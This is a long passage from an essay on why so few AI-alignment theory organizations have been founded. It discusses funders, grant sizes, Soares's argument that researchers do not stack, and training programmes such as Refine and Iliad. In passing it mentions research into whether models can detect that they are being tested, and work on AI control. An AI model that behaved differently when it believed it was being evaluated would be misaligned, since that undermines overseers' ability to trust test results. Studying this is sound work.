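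Philanthropic budgets kept growing. Coefficient Giving's total giving across all causes rose by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its technical safety team also grew. MATS's fellowship stream page, *Coefficient Giving*, lists at least three members of the team, two of whom include "Founding and Field-Building" among their subjects. Even so, Coefficient Giving was still struggling to recruit grantmakers in May 2026, three years after Cotra described the same shortage.

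### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project gives the best evidence of how researchers respond to an offer of money. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, and AISI's *How to apply* set a deadline of 10 September, six weeks later. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or about 7.5% of all applications.

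By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received an average of about £450,000 each.

AISI sought theorists. ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists AISI's priorities from the most theoretical to the most empirical, beginning with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the organizers said they had deliberately focused on areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. In statements that UK AISI published, two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised its interest in provable guarantees.

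The full balance between theory and experiment among the 60 projects is unclear, but the ones with public descriptions include both:

- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences. They are also studying whether designers could shape that behaviour by choosing what the system remembers and forgets.
- Ben Van Roy of Stanford is developing a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
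- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. This would make it easier to predict what kind of model comes out of training.
- Researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) are studying whether models can detect that someone is testing them. This is an empirical project, and the grant pays five people full-time for two years.

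Established academics in economics, statistics and physics were evidently willing to work on alignment when a funder paid them. But they could keep their posts, so the response is better evidence about the supply of research leads than about the supply of founders. If only 10% of the 800 applications were mainly mathematical, and one in 20 of those applicants would have left a university to start an organization, there would be 80 mathematical applicants and four potential founders. Four theory groups started in 2023 and 2024. Both fractions are guesses, and the second could easily be zero.

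The project could fund independent organizations. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that is building an AI system meant to be safe by design. In February 2026 AISI said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also mentioned a second round. AISI now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, so people who hoped to found a group with that money cannot count on it. AISI still expects to run other academic grant schemes.

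### ARIA's £18 million for one organization

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, was willing to fund an organization that had not yet been founded. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for a single £18 million award, to be spent by the end of 2027, and explicitly welcomed new founding teams. The winner would have done machine-learning research to support those guarantees, so it would have been a borderline case of a theory organization.

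The conditions show how much more than mathematics such a founder needed:

- The organization had to be a British nonprofit. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate one.
- Applicants needed at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. This was more than 25 times Timaeus's first grant, even before converting pounds to dollars.
- The organization needed world-class cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about its technology served humanity.
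- In a proposal of at most 50 pages, applicants could spend up to 10 on technical questions and up to 40 on organizational ones, such as legal structure, staff incentives and how they would recruit a chief executive.

ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. So at least a few groups were willing to try this, though some may have belonged to existing institutions.

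ARIA then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities the new team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. He told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team, and one of them suggested stopping immediately.

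No team received the £18 million, but this is weak evidence that suitable founders were missing. Dalrymple decided not to award the money close to the application deadline, saying that the organization it would have funded had become less useful. ARIA turned to computer security, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software correct. Another ARIA call funds teams to work in eight-week cycles, which would be a poor fit for a theorist who expects to spend years on definitions.

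ARIA did fund mathematics in another part of the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, including 16 at universities, two by independent researchers and four at other organizations. One grant, made through the nonprofit ALTER, supports Vanessa Kosoy's research on agents that learn. Another supports Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex, who uses computational mechanics, the theory on which Simplex is based. The four organizations also include Topos Research UK and the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification. Their founders and starting dates are unclear from the list, but some may be theory organizations missing from the count of five.

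Researchers were not entirely free to use this money on their own agendas, because ARIA asked the 22 teams to work towards a shared product, a set of mathematical languages in which people and AI systems can describe the world, state safety requirements and write proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians whose programmes did not fit that goal would have had to look for funding elsewhere.

### What theory groups managed to raise

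Timaeus received $143,000 in August 2023, about two months after its founders began planning. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes this as the group's initial funding. Manifund's regranting programme lets selected individuals give away money on their own judgement. Four of them backed Timaeus, including Evan Hubinger, who had supervised Hoogland at MATS, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS.

Funders who already knew a founder's work did not need 100 hours to assess it. This helped Timaeus start quickly, but a mathematician without such contacts could not have been funded the same way. The grant was also small. It would have paid one or two people for a year at the salaries Timaeus later advertised, and it was less than a third of what Hobbhahn wanted to give Hoogland. Manifund cites Timaeus as a success while raising money for more regranting, so its account does not show how many similar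 grants failed.

The other histories are less complete.

| Group | What it had when it sought money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Four founders, an agenda and research in progress | $143,000 in August 2023 |
| Orthogonal | One founder, an agenda and interested researchers | Sought money in 2023; outcome unclear |
| Cadenza Labs | A group formed at MATS, with a research lead | Sought further money in 2023; outcome unclear |
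| Dovetail | One leader and a previous volunteer project | $60,000 for a fellowship, then a grant from ARIA |
| CORAL | Researchers and an agenda | Raised nothing from its request on Manifund; may have had other funding |
| Resolution | Seven founders from Timaeus and AISI | $108 million, and $52 million more on conditions |

Cadenza Labs came out of the same MATS programme as Timaeus, though its work was less clearly theoretical. Its research lead was Kaarel, whom Hobbhahn had named alongside Hoogland as someone worth funding. In the autumn of 2023 the group was looking for money, and one of its members replied to the post to say so and to agree with it. Cadenza may have raised what it needed later.

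At least two groups, Orthogonal and Cadenza, therefore had people and a research direction in 2023 but not enough money. The clearest cases of money being available without enough people to use it are more recent. Coefficient Giving made $52 million of Resolution's grant depend partly on hiring, and Resolution called the shortage of experienced researchers a bottleneck to deploying funding. Attendees at a 2026 summit reportedly agreed that talent was scarcer than money, but by then the field had much more money than when Leake and Kaarel were looking for support.

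The main shortage may therefore have shifted from money to founders between 2023 and 2026. A founder who was ready in 2025 would often have needed a research post a few years earlier, when the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money and Cotra was assessing technical grants alone. The shortage of founders in 2026 could partly be a result of people not getting funding in 2023. Alternatively, funders may have judged the unfunded teams correctly, and more money would have bought little useful research. The histories of two or three groups are not enough to show which explanation is right.

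### Whether secure funding would create founders

Hobbhahn thought insecure funding kept many people out. He wrote that almost nobody with a family or an established career would risk living on short grants as an independent researcher, and that in his experience women were less willing to do so than men. One reader said they would have left a machine-learning job and taken a pay cut to work in AI safety, but could not find a post. Another said that several friends with doctorates disliked their software jobs and would join him for a year or more if he had funding.

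These people mostly wanted to join an organization someone else had started. Hobbhahn believed that many others were in the same position, and that one person committing to found a group might be enough to bring them together. More secure funding would help such a founder hire, but it might not lead anyone to start a group.

The reader with the willing friends wanted to found an interpretability group. Incubators and investors had rejected him, and he thought a co-founder would have improved some of his applications. But a potential co-founder might reasonably wait for funding before leaving a job. A small grant to both of them for a few months could break this deadlock, which is roughly what Hobbhahn proposed.

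Jobs at AI companies make founding an organization a harder choice. Hobbhahn observed that people with enough experience to lead research usually went to large AI companies, which offered high pay, computing power and strong colleagues. One commenter asked why safety organizations advertised such high salaries if good applicants were so plentiful. These organizations probably had too many junior applicants and were competing for a few senior ones, which would explain how Hobbhahn could see a surplus of talent in a field that was short of founders. A funder who wanted more people to found theory organizations would therefore have to match what senior people could earn elsewhere, not just offer more posts.

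Short grants are a particular problem for theory. The longest grant described here lasts three years, and most last two or less. If a founder with a two-year grant spends the first six months hiring people and teaching them the agenda, and the last six months raising money, the team has one year for undisturbed research. An evaluation group can produce several results in a year, but a theory group may still be deciding how to define its problem, and would have to ask for more money before it had a theorem to show.

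Some theory founders took the risk anyway. Murfet left his tenured post for Timaeus, and Riechers turned down the position in Spain. Both seem to have cared more about having an agenda they believed in and partners to pursue it with than about security, though they may be unusual.

A funder could test whether financial insecurity deters founders by offering five-year salaries to mathematicians who already know the alignment problem, without requiring them to found anything at first. If several built research groups by the third year, insecurity had probably kept them from doing so earlier. If they accepted the money but continued to work alone, the more likely obstacle was that they did not want to run an organization or had no research programme that needed one.

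## Was the missing input a research agenda rather than a person?

An organization is useful when a problem splits into parts that several people can work on at once, and alignment theory may have had few problems like that. If so, even a mathematician with five years of guaranteed salary would have had little reason to hire anyone, and neither more founders nor more money would have produced many more theory organizations.

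Evaluation work is easy to divide among people. Someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can plan 40 test tasks, give eight to each of five colleagues and combine the results a month later. It is harder to divide the work of defining what it means for one AI system to trust another. Five people can propose five definitions, but until they settle on one, nobody can prove theorems for the others to build on. A second researcher might help by criticizing the first one's ideas, but a tenth would mostly add time spent in meetings. Theorists who saw their subject this way had good reason not to found organizations.

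### Soares on researchers who do not stack

Nate Soares of MIRI made a related argument in *AI alignment researchers don't seem to stack* (2023). Researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Soares thought that skilled newcomers with their own vision nearly always set off in a new direction. Paul Christiano's work did not speed up that of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the arrival of John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy did not speed up either of them. Soares guessed that a few like-minded researchers and some operations staff could roughly double a visionary's speed. He thought it healthy for a young field to grow by adding new directions, but worried that this would take too long.

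Suppose one research programme would succeed after 20 years of its author's work. Helpers who double the author's speed would cut that to 10. Nine more visionaries with their own programmes would not speed up the first one, but one of them might have a programme that needs only five years.

This could mean that founders are even scarcer than they look. If ten visionaries could speed up one another's work, they could all work for one founder. If they can't, each needs a separate organization, and most of them would probably rather do research than run it. But it could also mean that the field is not ready for organizations. The money that pays one visionary and nine helpers, who double the visionary's speed, could instead pay ten people to pursue ten ideas. A funder who doesn't know which idea will work might well prefer to fund all ten, and would have no reason to regret the small number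 of theory organizations.

MATS interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety in early 2024, and the results fit the first reading. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, the resulting report, calls people who link theory to experiment "Connectors" and names Christiano as an example. It found that most small research groups were built around one Connector, who had started the group to pursue their own vision and had little need for another. Some interviewees wanted roughly 50 more people to run experiments, ten to manage them and only one or two Connectors. A researcher with an original agenda would therefore have struggled to find a job at an existing group, and would have had to start a new one or work alone.

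One commenter pointed out that asking organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found organizations. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that visionaries don't fit into each other's groups than that the field has enough visionaries.

Resolution is trying to put several visionaries in one organization without placing any of them under another's research programme. A handful of research directors are to choose their own directions, hire their own staff and keep their own team cultures, while reporting to Geoffrey Irving. Its founders differ most from Soares in expecting the programmes to help each other. For example, research on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures in complexity theory that other specialists in that subject might be able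 to prove. Singular learning theory might help researchers decide when to intervene in a model's training, and work on debate might help them decide what to change. If such exchanges prove common, Soares's observation may have been partly a result of researchers working in separate places. The plan is still mostly a forecast, though it draws on the founders' earlier experience of working together.

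### Whether founders need an agenda of their own

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn conceded it was technically true that AI safety needed great agendas more than organizations, but he asked where agendas were supposed to come from. People usually learned to develop one under a mentor or through years of research, and then large AI companies hired them. He thought others could learn on the job, and he knew many people who had never led research but whom he would trust with an agenda for three to ten people. For the first year or so, before developing their own ideas, they could replicate published work, extend someone else's agenda or take on projects that established groups had no time for.

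This advice suits experiments better than mathematics. Hobbhahn wrote that there was a long list of easy opportunities in empirical alignment. A new group can rerun a published experiment on a different model and learn something even if the result does not change. Rechecking a published proof usually teaches the field nothing, though the person who does it can learn from it. Altair's fellows at Dovetail, for instance, mostly wrote explanations of existing work.

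The sharpest criticism of Hobbhahn's advice came in a discussion of a plan to put something like it into practice. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program* announced a scheme to help people find co-founders, skills and funders, because Catalyze considered the small number of organizations a bottleneck. A commenter named Joe liked the idea but thought that new organizations would by default do work that was not particularly neglected, because the pressures that had shaped the existing field would shape them too. Joe's reasoning was that people tend to found groups in areas that already have jobs and training.

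Joe compared research directions to fruit on a tree. Making every kind of organization slightly easier to found lowers all the branches, but people still pick the lowest fruit first. To change which directions people choose, an incubator would have to give the most help to the hardest ones, for example by spending a lot of time helping people whose ideas were hard to explain. He thought the choice of direction mattered more than efficiency, because the value of organizations could differ a hundredfold and some would do harm. Organizations could in principle change direction later, but he thought they rarely did unless they had planned for it from the start.

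He then quoted Hobbhahn's advice and objected that it gave founders only two options, to already have a great agenda or to work on someone else's. He said they could also spend time understanding the problem and looking for new approaches, but founders rarely get that time if funders expect a concrete plan within a few months. A group with six months of funding to explore may close if it tries something risky, so Joe thought two years of guaranteed funding was a more realistic minimum. Alternatively, funders could give the organization a short grant and promise its members longer support. Catalyze thanked him and said it would consider his points, but did not answer them in detail.

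An invented example shows how short grants could make theory groups disappear from the record. Ten groups extend existing agendas and ten explore new ones. After six months, nine extenders have results, but only two explorers do. If funders renew only the groups with results, 11 survive and 18% of them are explorers. If the grants lasted two years and nine extenders and six explorers had results by then, 15 groups would survive and 40% would be explorers. Someone who counted organizations after the six-month grants might conclude that the field had few new agendas, when funders had stopped paying for them too early.

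According to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, funders of independent researchers said in 2024 that they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals within a few promising directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Those funders were considering individuals, so they may have judged organizations differently. Still, a theorist could have had an unusual agenda and found nobody willing to fund it.

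Kidd rejected the idea that agendas were scarce. *AI safety undervalues founders* lists eight areas that he thought could absorb many more people:

- AI control, which means limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model could do
- scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work too hard for people to check
- AI governance
- the safety of models that anyone can download
- mechanistic interpretability
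- unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model
- cooperative AI
- the safety of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power

Only the last is mainly mathematical. Scalable oversight includes the theory of debate, and cooperative AI draws on game theory, but researchers in both areas also run many experiments. Kidd meant these as examples and was not discussing theory in particular. His list supports the claim that AI safety as a whole had enough agendas, but he could have written the same list just as easily if theory had hardly any.

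Commenters on Kidd's post also doubted that an existing agenda makes founding easy. Neel, the MATS mentor who wanted founders to be experienced, expected most attempts to start mechanistic interpretability organizations to fail, even though that area has a well-developed agenda. Another commenter thought people should start organizations only to work on problems that everyone else was neglecting, and saw no point in a fifth evaluation company or a fourth interpretability lab. This second objection applies less to theoretical research. Timaeus was the only organization in the census built around singular learning theory, so another group extending that agenda would have been only the second.

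### Doubts that theory would matter in time

A mathematician with a good agenda could still have expected it to be useless. Theory can take decades, and many people in AI safety think AI systems more capable than humans could arrive within a few years. Yudkowsky, long the best-known advocate of agent foundations, came to believe there was too little time for it to have much effect. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written when the field had about 300 researchers, criticized many of them for doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. Developers might also ignore a successful theory if an easier method seemed good enough.

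Even people who have committed their careers to theory accept part of this. In June 2026 Resolution acknowledged that none of the existing theory nonprofits had yet changed how developers build the largest models, and called the difficulty of doing so within two or three years "immense". Mathematicians have proved that some simpler learning algorithms eventually behave well, but they have no comparable proofs for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions instead of supplying those proofs. It would then move actual training closer to the assumptions and test whether the methods work even where the assumptions don't hold exactly.

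The best-known recent defence of slow theoretical work is that AI systems could finish it. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could direct future AI systems doing research. If people have already worked out which questions matter, they can ask an AI system to continue from there instead of relying more on its judgement about what to study. He thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because work on interpretability or control is more likely to be useful soon without such help.

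Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines probably make this research about ten times less useful. He said half a paper on decision theory would be better than nothing, but its author could have spent the time on current models or policy. A mistaken paper might also lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. He suspected that theorists liked the argument partly because it gave them a reason to continue.

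Whether a tenfold reduction should change what anyone does depends on how valuable the work was to begin with. If an hour of theory would be worth twice as much as an hour of experiments with plenty of time available, a tenfold cut makes it worth a fifth as much. If it would be worth 20 times as much, it is still worth twice as much after the cut. Charbel-Raphaël did not derive his factor of ten, and Nesov did not estimate one, so their exchange clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it.

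Other commenters asked who would tell the AI systems to work on theory. Nikola Jurkovic thought AI companies would decide, so theorists needed credibility with their leaders. Wentworth disagreed because he expected at least one company to keep selling access to nearly its best models, which would let outsiders direct their own research. Thane Ruthenis answered that companies might stop selling models that were too useful for cyberattacks, or sell them only to large, trusted customers. By June 2026, Resolution's founders were planning for some of the most capable models to be unavailable to most people for long periods, which is closer to the scenario Ruthenis raised than to what Wentworth expected.

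Nesov's argument supports doing theory much more than it supports founding organizations to do it. One person can write down an unfinished programme clearly enough for a future AI system to continue it. An organization is more useful if theorists need security or credibility to get access to the best systems, and this may have become clearer only after 2025.

Doubt that theory would arrive in time could therefore have reduced foundings without any shortage of able people or open problems. It could also have caused the shortages that the other explanations describe. Mathematicians who expected theory to be too late would not have applied to theory streams, funders who agreed would have rejected the proposals, and people who might have written new agendas would have studied current models instead. Counting organizations cannot separate these effects from a lack of talent. It would be more informative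 to ask people who considered starting a theory group why they decided against it, and whether they would have gone ahead if they had expected to have 20 years.

### Telling a shortage of agendas from a shortage of founders

A research agenda usually comes with its author, so the agenda and the person tend to be present or missing together. The value of adding a new agenda or a new founder depends on whether founders can take over agendas that other people wrote.

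Let V be the number of people willing to found an organization around their own agenda, F the number of able founders with no agenda, and U the number of agendas whose authors will not found anything. Suppose that money is plentiful. If founders can adopt other people's agendas, the number of new organizations is

N = V + min(F, U).

If they cannot, N = V. The numbers in the table are invented. It starts with two people who have both an agenda and the will to found an organization, six founders without an agenda, and four agendas without a founder.

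| Change | New organizations if founders can adopt agendas | New organizations if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| Two more agendas without founders | 8 | 2 |
| Two more founders without agendas | 6 | 2 |
| Two more people with both | 8 | 4 |

If adoption works, agendas are the binding constraint in this example, since two founders are left over. If it doesn't, only people with both an agenda and the will to found an organization make any difference. An observer could blame a lack of agendas, citing the six idle founders, or a lack of founders, citing the four unused agendas. Hobbhahn's advice depends on adoption working, but Soares's argument gives reason to think it often fails for people with strong ideas of their own.

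Timaeus is the best example among the theory groups of organizers successfully adopting someone else's agenda. Hoogland and van Wingerden helped build an organization around Murfet's agenda, which suggests that organizers were the missing input. But the organizers' work was not fully separate from Murfet's, because by MATS's account Hoogland helped develop the agenda, and Murfet joined the effort himself. Timaeus would have been a much stricter test of whether organizers were the missing input if Murfet had refused to take part.

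The case of Simplex cannot show whether the missing input was a research agenda or a person, because Riechers found a partner and a reason to start an organization in the same conversations that turned computational mechanics into an alignment agenda.

A published agenda with no founder attached comes closer to an experiment. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for the Alignment Project, covers how training determines a model's behaviour in new situations. A model can score well in training and still act unsafely if its inputs change, someone attacks it or the reward was wrong. Anyone could have started an organization to work on this. None of the theory groups with known founders clearly began with outsiders taking up the institute's agenda, and three founders of Resolution, which also works on learning theory, came from the institute itself. That is some evidence that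 publishing problems is not enough. But the Alignment Project mostly gave grants for projects, many of them to academics who had no need to found anything, and a year or so is a short time for an outsider to build an organization.

Resolution reported that Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant only six weeks after their first conversation. The funder evidently acted fast once a suitable proposal appeared. But the founders brought their agendas, their reputations and some of their colleagues, so the speed of the grant doesn't show which of these the funder had been missing.

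Resolution's search for research directors could be more revealing. It lists scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of models' personas as areas of interest, and says the final selection depends on which directors join. If it wanted a game theory division but found nobody able to lead one, the missing input would be a person, since the area already has open problems. If able candidates applied but could not describe work that would occupy a team for several years, the missing input would be an agenda. However, directors will have much of their fundraising and administration done for them, so some who accept might not otherwise have started an organization.

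## Can programmes turn mathematicians into founders?

If the right programme existed, a mathematician who lacks alignment knowledge, partners and management experience might gain some of these in a few months. Since 2022, several programmes have tried to produce alignment researchers with their own agendas or people who can start organizations. Refine looked for independent thinkers and helped them develop new agendas. Iliad teaches alignment to people with mathematical training. General incubators recruit founders and let them work on any part of AI safety.

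### Refine and the attempt to create new agendas

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran the Refine programme from August to October 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) gives the organizer's reasoning. Nearly every existing programme paired newcomers with an established researcher, and the newcomers absorbed that researcher's view of the problem. People who worked alone got almost no feedback. The organizer wanted more researchers like Christiano, Kosoy and Wentworth, who each had a distinct approach.

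Refine selected people mainly for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, then for understanding of alignment. Mathematical ability was not a criterion. The organizer thought people often wrongly assume that conceptual researchers must master mathematics and philosophy, since a lot of good work used only the basics of both. Conceptual research here means working out what the alignment problem consists of and what could solve it, with or without theorems. Refine therefore tested whether a programme can produce new agendas, but not specifically mathematical ones.

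The five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and ways of reasoning about alignment. They spent the next ten weeks producing ideas. Each participant proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, strengths and failings with the organizer. If the discussion led to a new direction, the participant followed it. Otherwise, they wrote up the idea and started on another. The organizer mentored everyone himself, partly to avoid pushing people towards an existing agenda and partly to save established researchers' time. Five of those researchers, including Kosoy and Hubinger, agreed to judge some of the results.

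In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organizer scored the programme zero out of five a few weeks after it ended. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but neither idea was radically different from existing approaches. Another was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

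He was happier with other results. The participants wrote about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Several established researchers thought the participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end, but others were critical, and some participants had already worked in the field before the programme.

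Refine's results would have looked better a year later. Its five participants were Tamsin Leake, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Linda Linsefors, Paul Bricman and Chin Ze Shen. In 2023 Leake started Orthogonal around her own agenda, and Gietelink Oldenziel helped start Timaeus. So at least two of the five founded or co-founded a theory organization within about a year, compared with three of the more than 527 researchers MATS has trained.

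This comparison favours Refine because it chose people for their independence. According to Conjecture, two of the five already knew the field well when they arrived, and two others had thought about alignment a lot on their own. They might have founded the same groups without it. Timaeus's agenda also came from Murfet, not from anything Gietelink Oldenziel is known to have developed at Refine. Leake is the only participant who clearly went on to lead both an agenda and an organization.

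The organizer thought he had not focused the programme enough on its goal. He had advertised on websites and chat servers for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were similar to one another and he had no real chance of finding, say, a linguist or a sociologist. Those channels would also have missed most professional mathematicians. He wished he had given participants a brief overview of existing research and had them look for flaws in models of alignment from the start.

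Conjecture planned no second cohort of Refine. The organizer thought MATS was expanding conceptual research well, and he had come to suspect that training new researchers only passes the hardest questions to the next generation. He had his own plan for working on those questions, and thought he was worse at field-building than nearly everyone he knew who did it. Refine ended partly because he preferred research, and the same preference may keep mathematicians from founding organizations.

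A commenter pointed out that MATS, unlike Refine, gave each participant a mentor and did not emphasize new agendas. A newer seminar, AFFINE, is closer to Refine. Its retrospective describes an intensive retreat built on peer tutoring, where participants looked for new ways to frame the deepest difficulties of alignment. It is unclear whether anyone has turned a frame from the retreat into an agenda.

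### Iliad's conferences, residency and courses

Iliad starts with people who already have mathematical training and tries to give them background in alignment. It began with conferences. David Udell, who posts many of Iliad's announcements, dates the first to summer 2024. Iliad scheduled the third for August 2026 in Berkeley. It also scheduled a smaller meeting on agent foundations, with about 35 people, for March at Carnegie Mellon University. Conferences can bring founders together, as the 2023 meeting on singular learning theory helped do for Timaeus. But five days is too short for a mathematician to learn a new field and plan several years of research.

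Iliad and PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence) tried a longer format in January and February 2026. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* offered doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, or people with equivalent experience, six weeks of mentored work in London. Residents could choose from 35 topics, including computational mechanics, heuristic arguments and debate. The organizers marked 20 topics as more developed and left the others largely for residents to shape.

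Each resident was supposed to finish with a research proposal. Iliad would help send it to funders such as Open Philanthropy and the UK AI Security Institute, in the hope of winning another 6 to 24 months of support. The stated aim was for residents to raise money "to either start new research groups or to support other research projects", so a resident who won a grant to continue alone or at a university would have counted as a success. Exceptional applicants could take part remotely so they could keep their academic jobs.

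It is unclear how many residents won funding or whether any started a group. Six weeks was also short, since Dovetail's fellows needed about three months to get up to speed, although the residents probably had more research experience.

Later in 2026, Iliad replaced the residency with a taught course called the Intensive and a mentored research programme called the Fellowship.

| Programme | Length | Financial support | Intended participants | Known cohort size |
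|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency, January 2026 | 6 weeks | $6,000 to $15,000 in total | Doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, or equivalent | Unclear |
| Intensive, six rounds from April to November 2026 | 3 or 4 weeks | $5,000 in total | People with strong mathematical backgrounds | 16 in April |
| Fellowship, from June 2026 | 11 to 14 weeks | $6,000 a month in the September round | Doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, or equivalent | Unclear |

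Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), the notice for both autumn programmes, gives "estimated mathematical strength" as the basis for selection. The Intensive's early standard was fairly modest. Iliad accepted 16 of the 40 people who applied for April, and an organizer told someone who had studied calculus and probability at university and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis that they would probably have got in. Another person, who asked under *Announcing* whether a physics degree and some proof-based courses were enough, was told that they were and that the AI model Claude could fill in the rest. Students at this level can learn alignment theory, but most would need years of further study before they could lead a mathematical programme as Murfet or Riechers did.

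The Fellowship has stricter entry requirements. An AI-written listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives a doctorate or postdoctoral position as a requirement, but Iliad says it accepts equivalent experience. It expects successful applicants to have done substantial research that relied on mathematics or to have proved themselves on the Intensive. According to the same listing, fellows write a research proposal and get help finding 6 to 24 months of further funding, so the residency's route to starting a new group remains open.

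On the Intensive, students spend about six and a half hours a day on lectures, exercises and code. Iliad had about 20 people prepare the materials, which cover a different subject each day, but none of the subjects is fundraising, hiring or management. On the day about debate, for example, students learn to prove that ideal debaters can convince a judge with little computing power of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Another day includes Löb's theorem, a result in logic that makes it hard for an agent to prove that a modified version of itself would be safe.

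Most of April's participants liked the course and recommended it to others, but some complained about uneven teaching, and not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. One reader also objected to the materials' claim that any agent that reliably avoids being exploited in trades must behave as if it were maximizing a single measure of value. The argument starts from an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which a clever opponent could lead through a circle of trades that each look acceptable but leave it poorer. The reader thought the dispute had mostly been resolved in his favour. Students can learn this argument in a day, but a founder who wants to build years of work on it has to judge whether the objection is right.

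In August 2026 Iliad added three more Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December, with a choice of London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Iliad (2026) said it did this because timelines are short and it had enough good applicants. Gietelink Oldenziel has written that the world may be on track for superintelligence by Christmas if developers keep racing. If that is right, people finishing the December cohort in March 2027 would be too late to found anything useful. On longer timelines, the extra cohorts could produce more potential founders.

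Iliad has said that Intensive cohorts could grow to 30 if it receives enough good applications. If each of the five rounds after April has 16 to 30 participants, the six rounds will have taught 96 to 166 people. This rough estimate assumes, too generously, that they all have the mathematics and context to lead a programme. If 5% are also willing and able to run an organization, as in the earlier invented example, about five to eight of them could found one alone. At the pessimistic rate of 1%, only one or two could.

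Universities are also giving mathematicians time to learn about alignment. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) offers two-year postdoctoral posts on mathematical foundations with the Fields Institute in Toronto. A Fields Academy graduate course on mathematics for AI safety includes Iliad's curriculum in its suggested reading. Two years is long enough to develop a research agenda, but a postdoctoral researcher who succeeds may look for a professorship instead of founding an organization.

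### Which organizations has Iliad incubated?

In the spring of 2026, Iliad said it hoped to incubate groups like Timaeus and Simplex. In a later job advertisement, Iliad wrote that it already incubates research organizations and an academic journal, but it did not name the organizations. The job involved managing Iliad's relationships with them and writing Iliad's grant applications.

Timaeus and Simplex existed before the residency, Intensive and Fellowship, so none of these programmes produced them. Iliad may have incubated other groups since, but none of the three programmes has clearly led to the founding of a theory organization.

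Iliad could also help mathematicians who never want to run an independent charity. An umbrella organization can employ staff, raise money and keep accounts for several small groups. Ashgro did part of this for Timaeus by holding its money. If Iliad offers these services, research leads would have less to manage and would not need to be as willing to run an organization, though someone would still have to direct the research and choose whom to hire.

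### Incubators that leave the subject to the founder

General incubators look first for people who want to start something. An early attempt, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, spent a year from April 2020 testing ways to help people found nonprofits and companies concerned with the long-term future, according to the project's retrospective. Catalyze Impact later built a programme specifically for AI safety. Its pilot took place in London in the winter of 2024–25 and supported eleven organizations:

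- Wiser Human and Luthien work on AI control.
- Lyra Research and a company that had not yet announced its name use AI agents to automate safety research.
- Anchor Research tests how AI agents behave over days or weeks.
- TamperSec protects AI chips from physical attacks.
- Netholabs records the brains of mice in order to build digital models of them.
- Aintelope simulates brain-like mechanisms to study cooperation and social behaviour.
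- More Light protects whistleblowers at AI companies.
- AI Leadership Collective runs fellowships for employees of those companies.
- Live Theory designs AI tools that adapt research ideas to different contexts.

None of the eleven does mathematical theory. Live Theory comes closest. Its founder, Sahil, thinks no single fixed definition can capture concepts such as deception, and wants AI systems to produce theories that change with the situation. But Live Theory's main output is a method and a platform, not mathematics.

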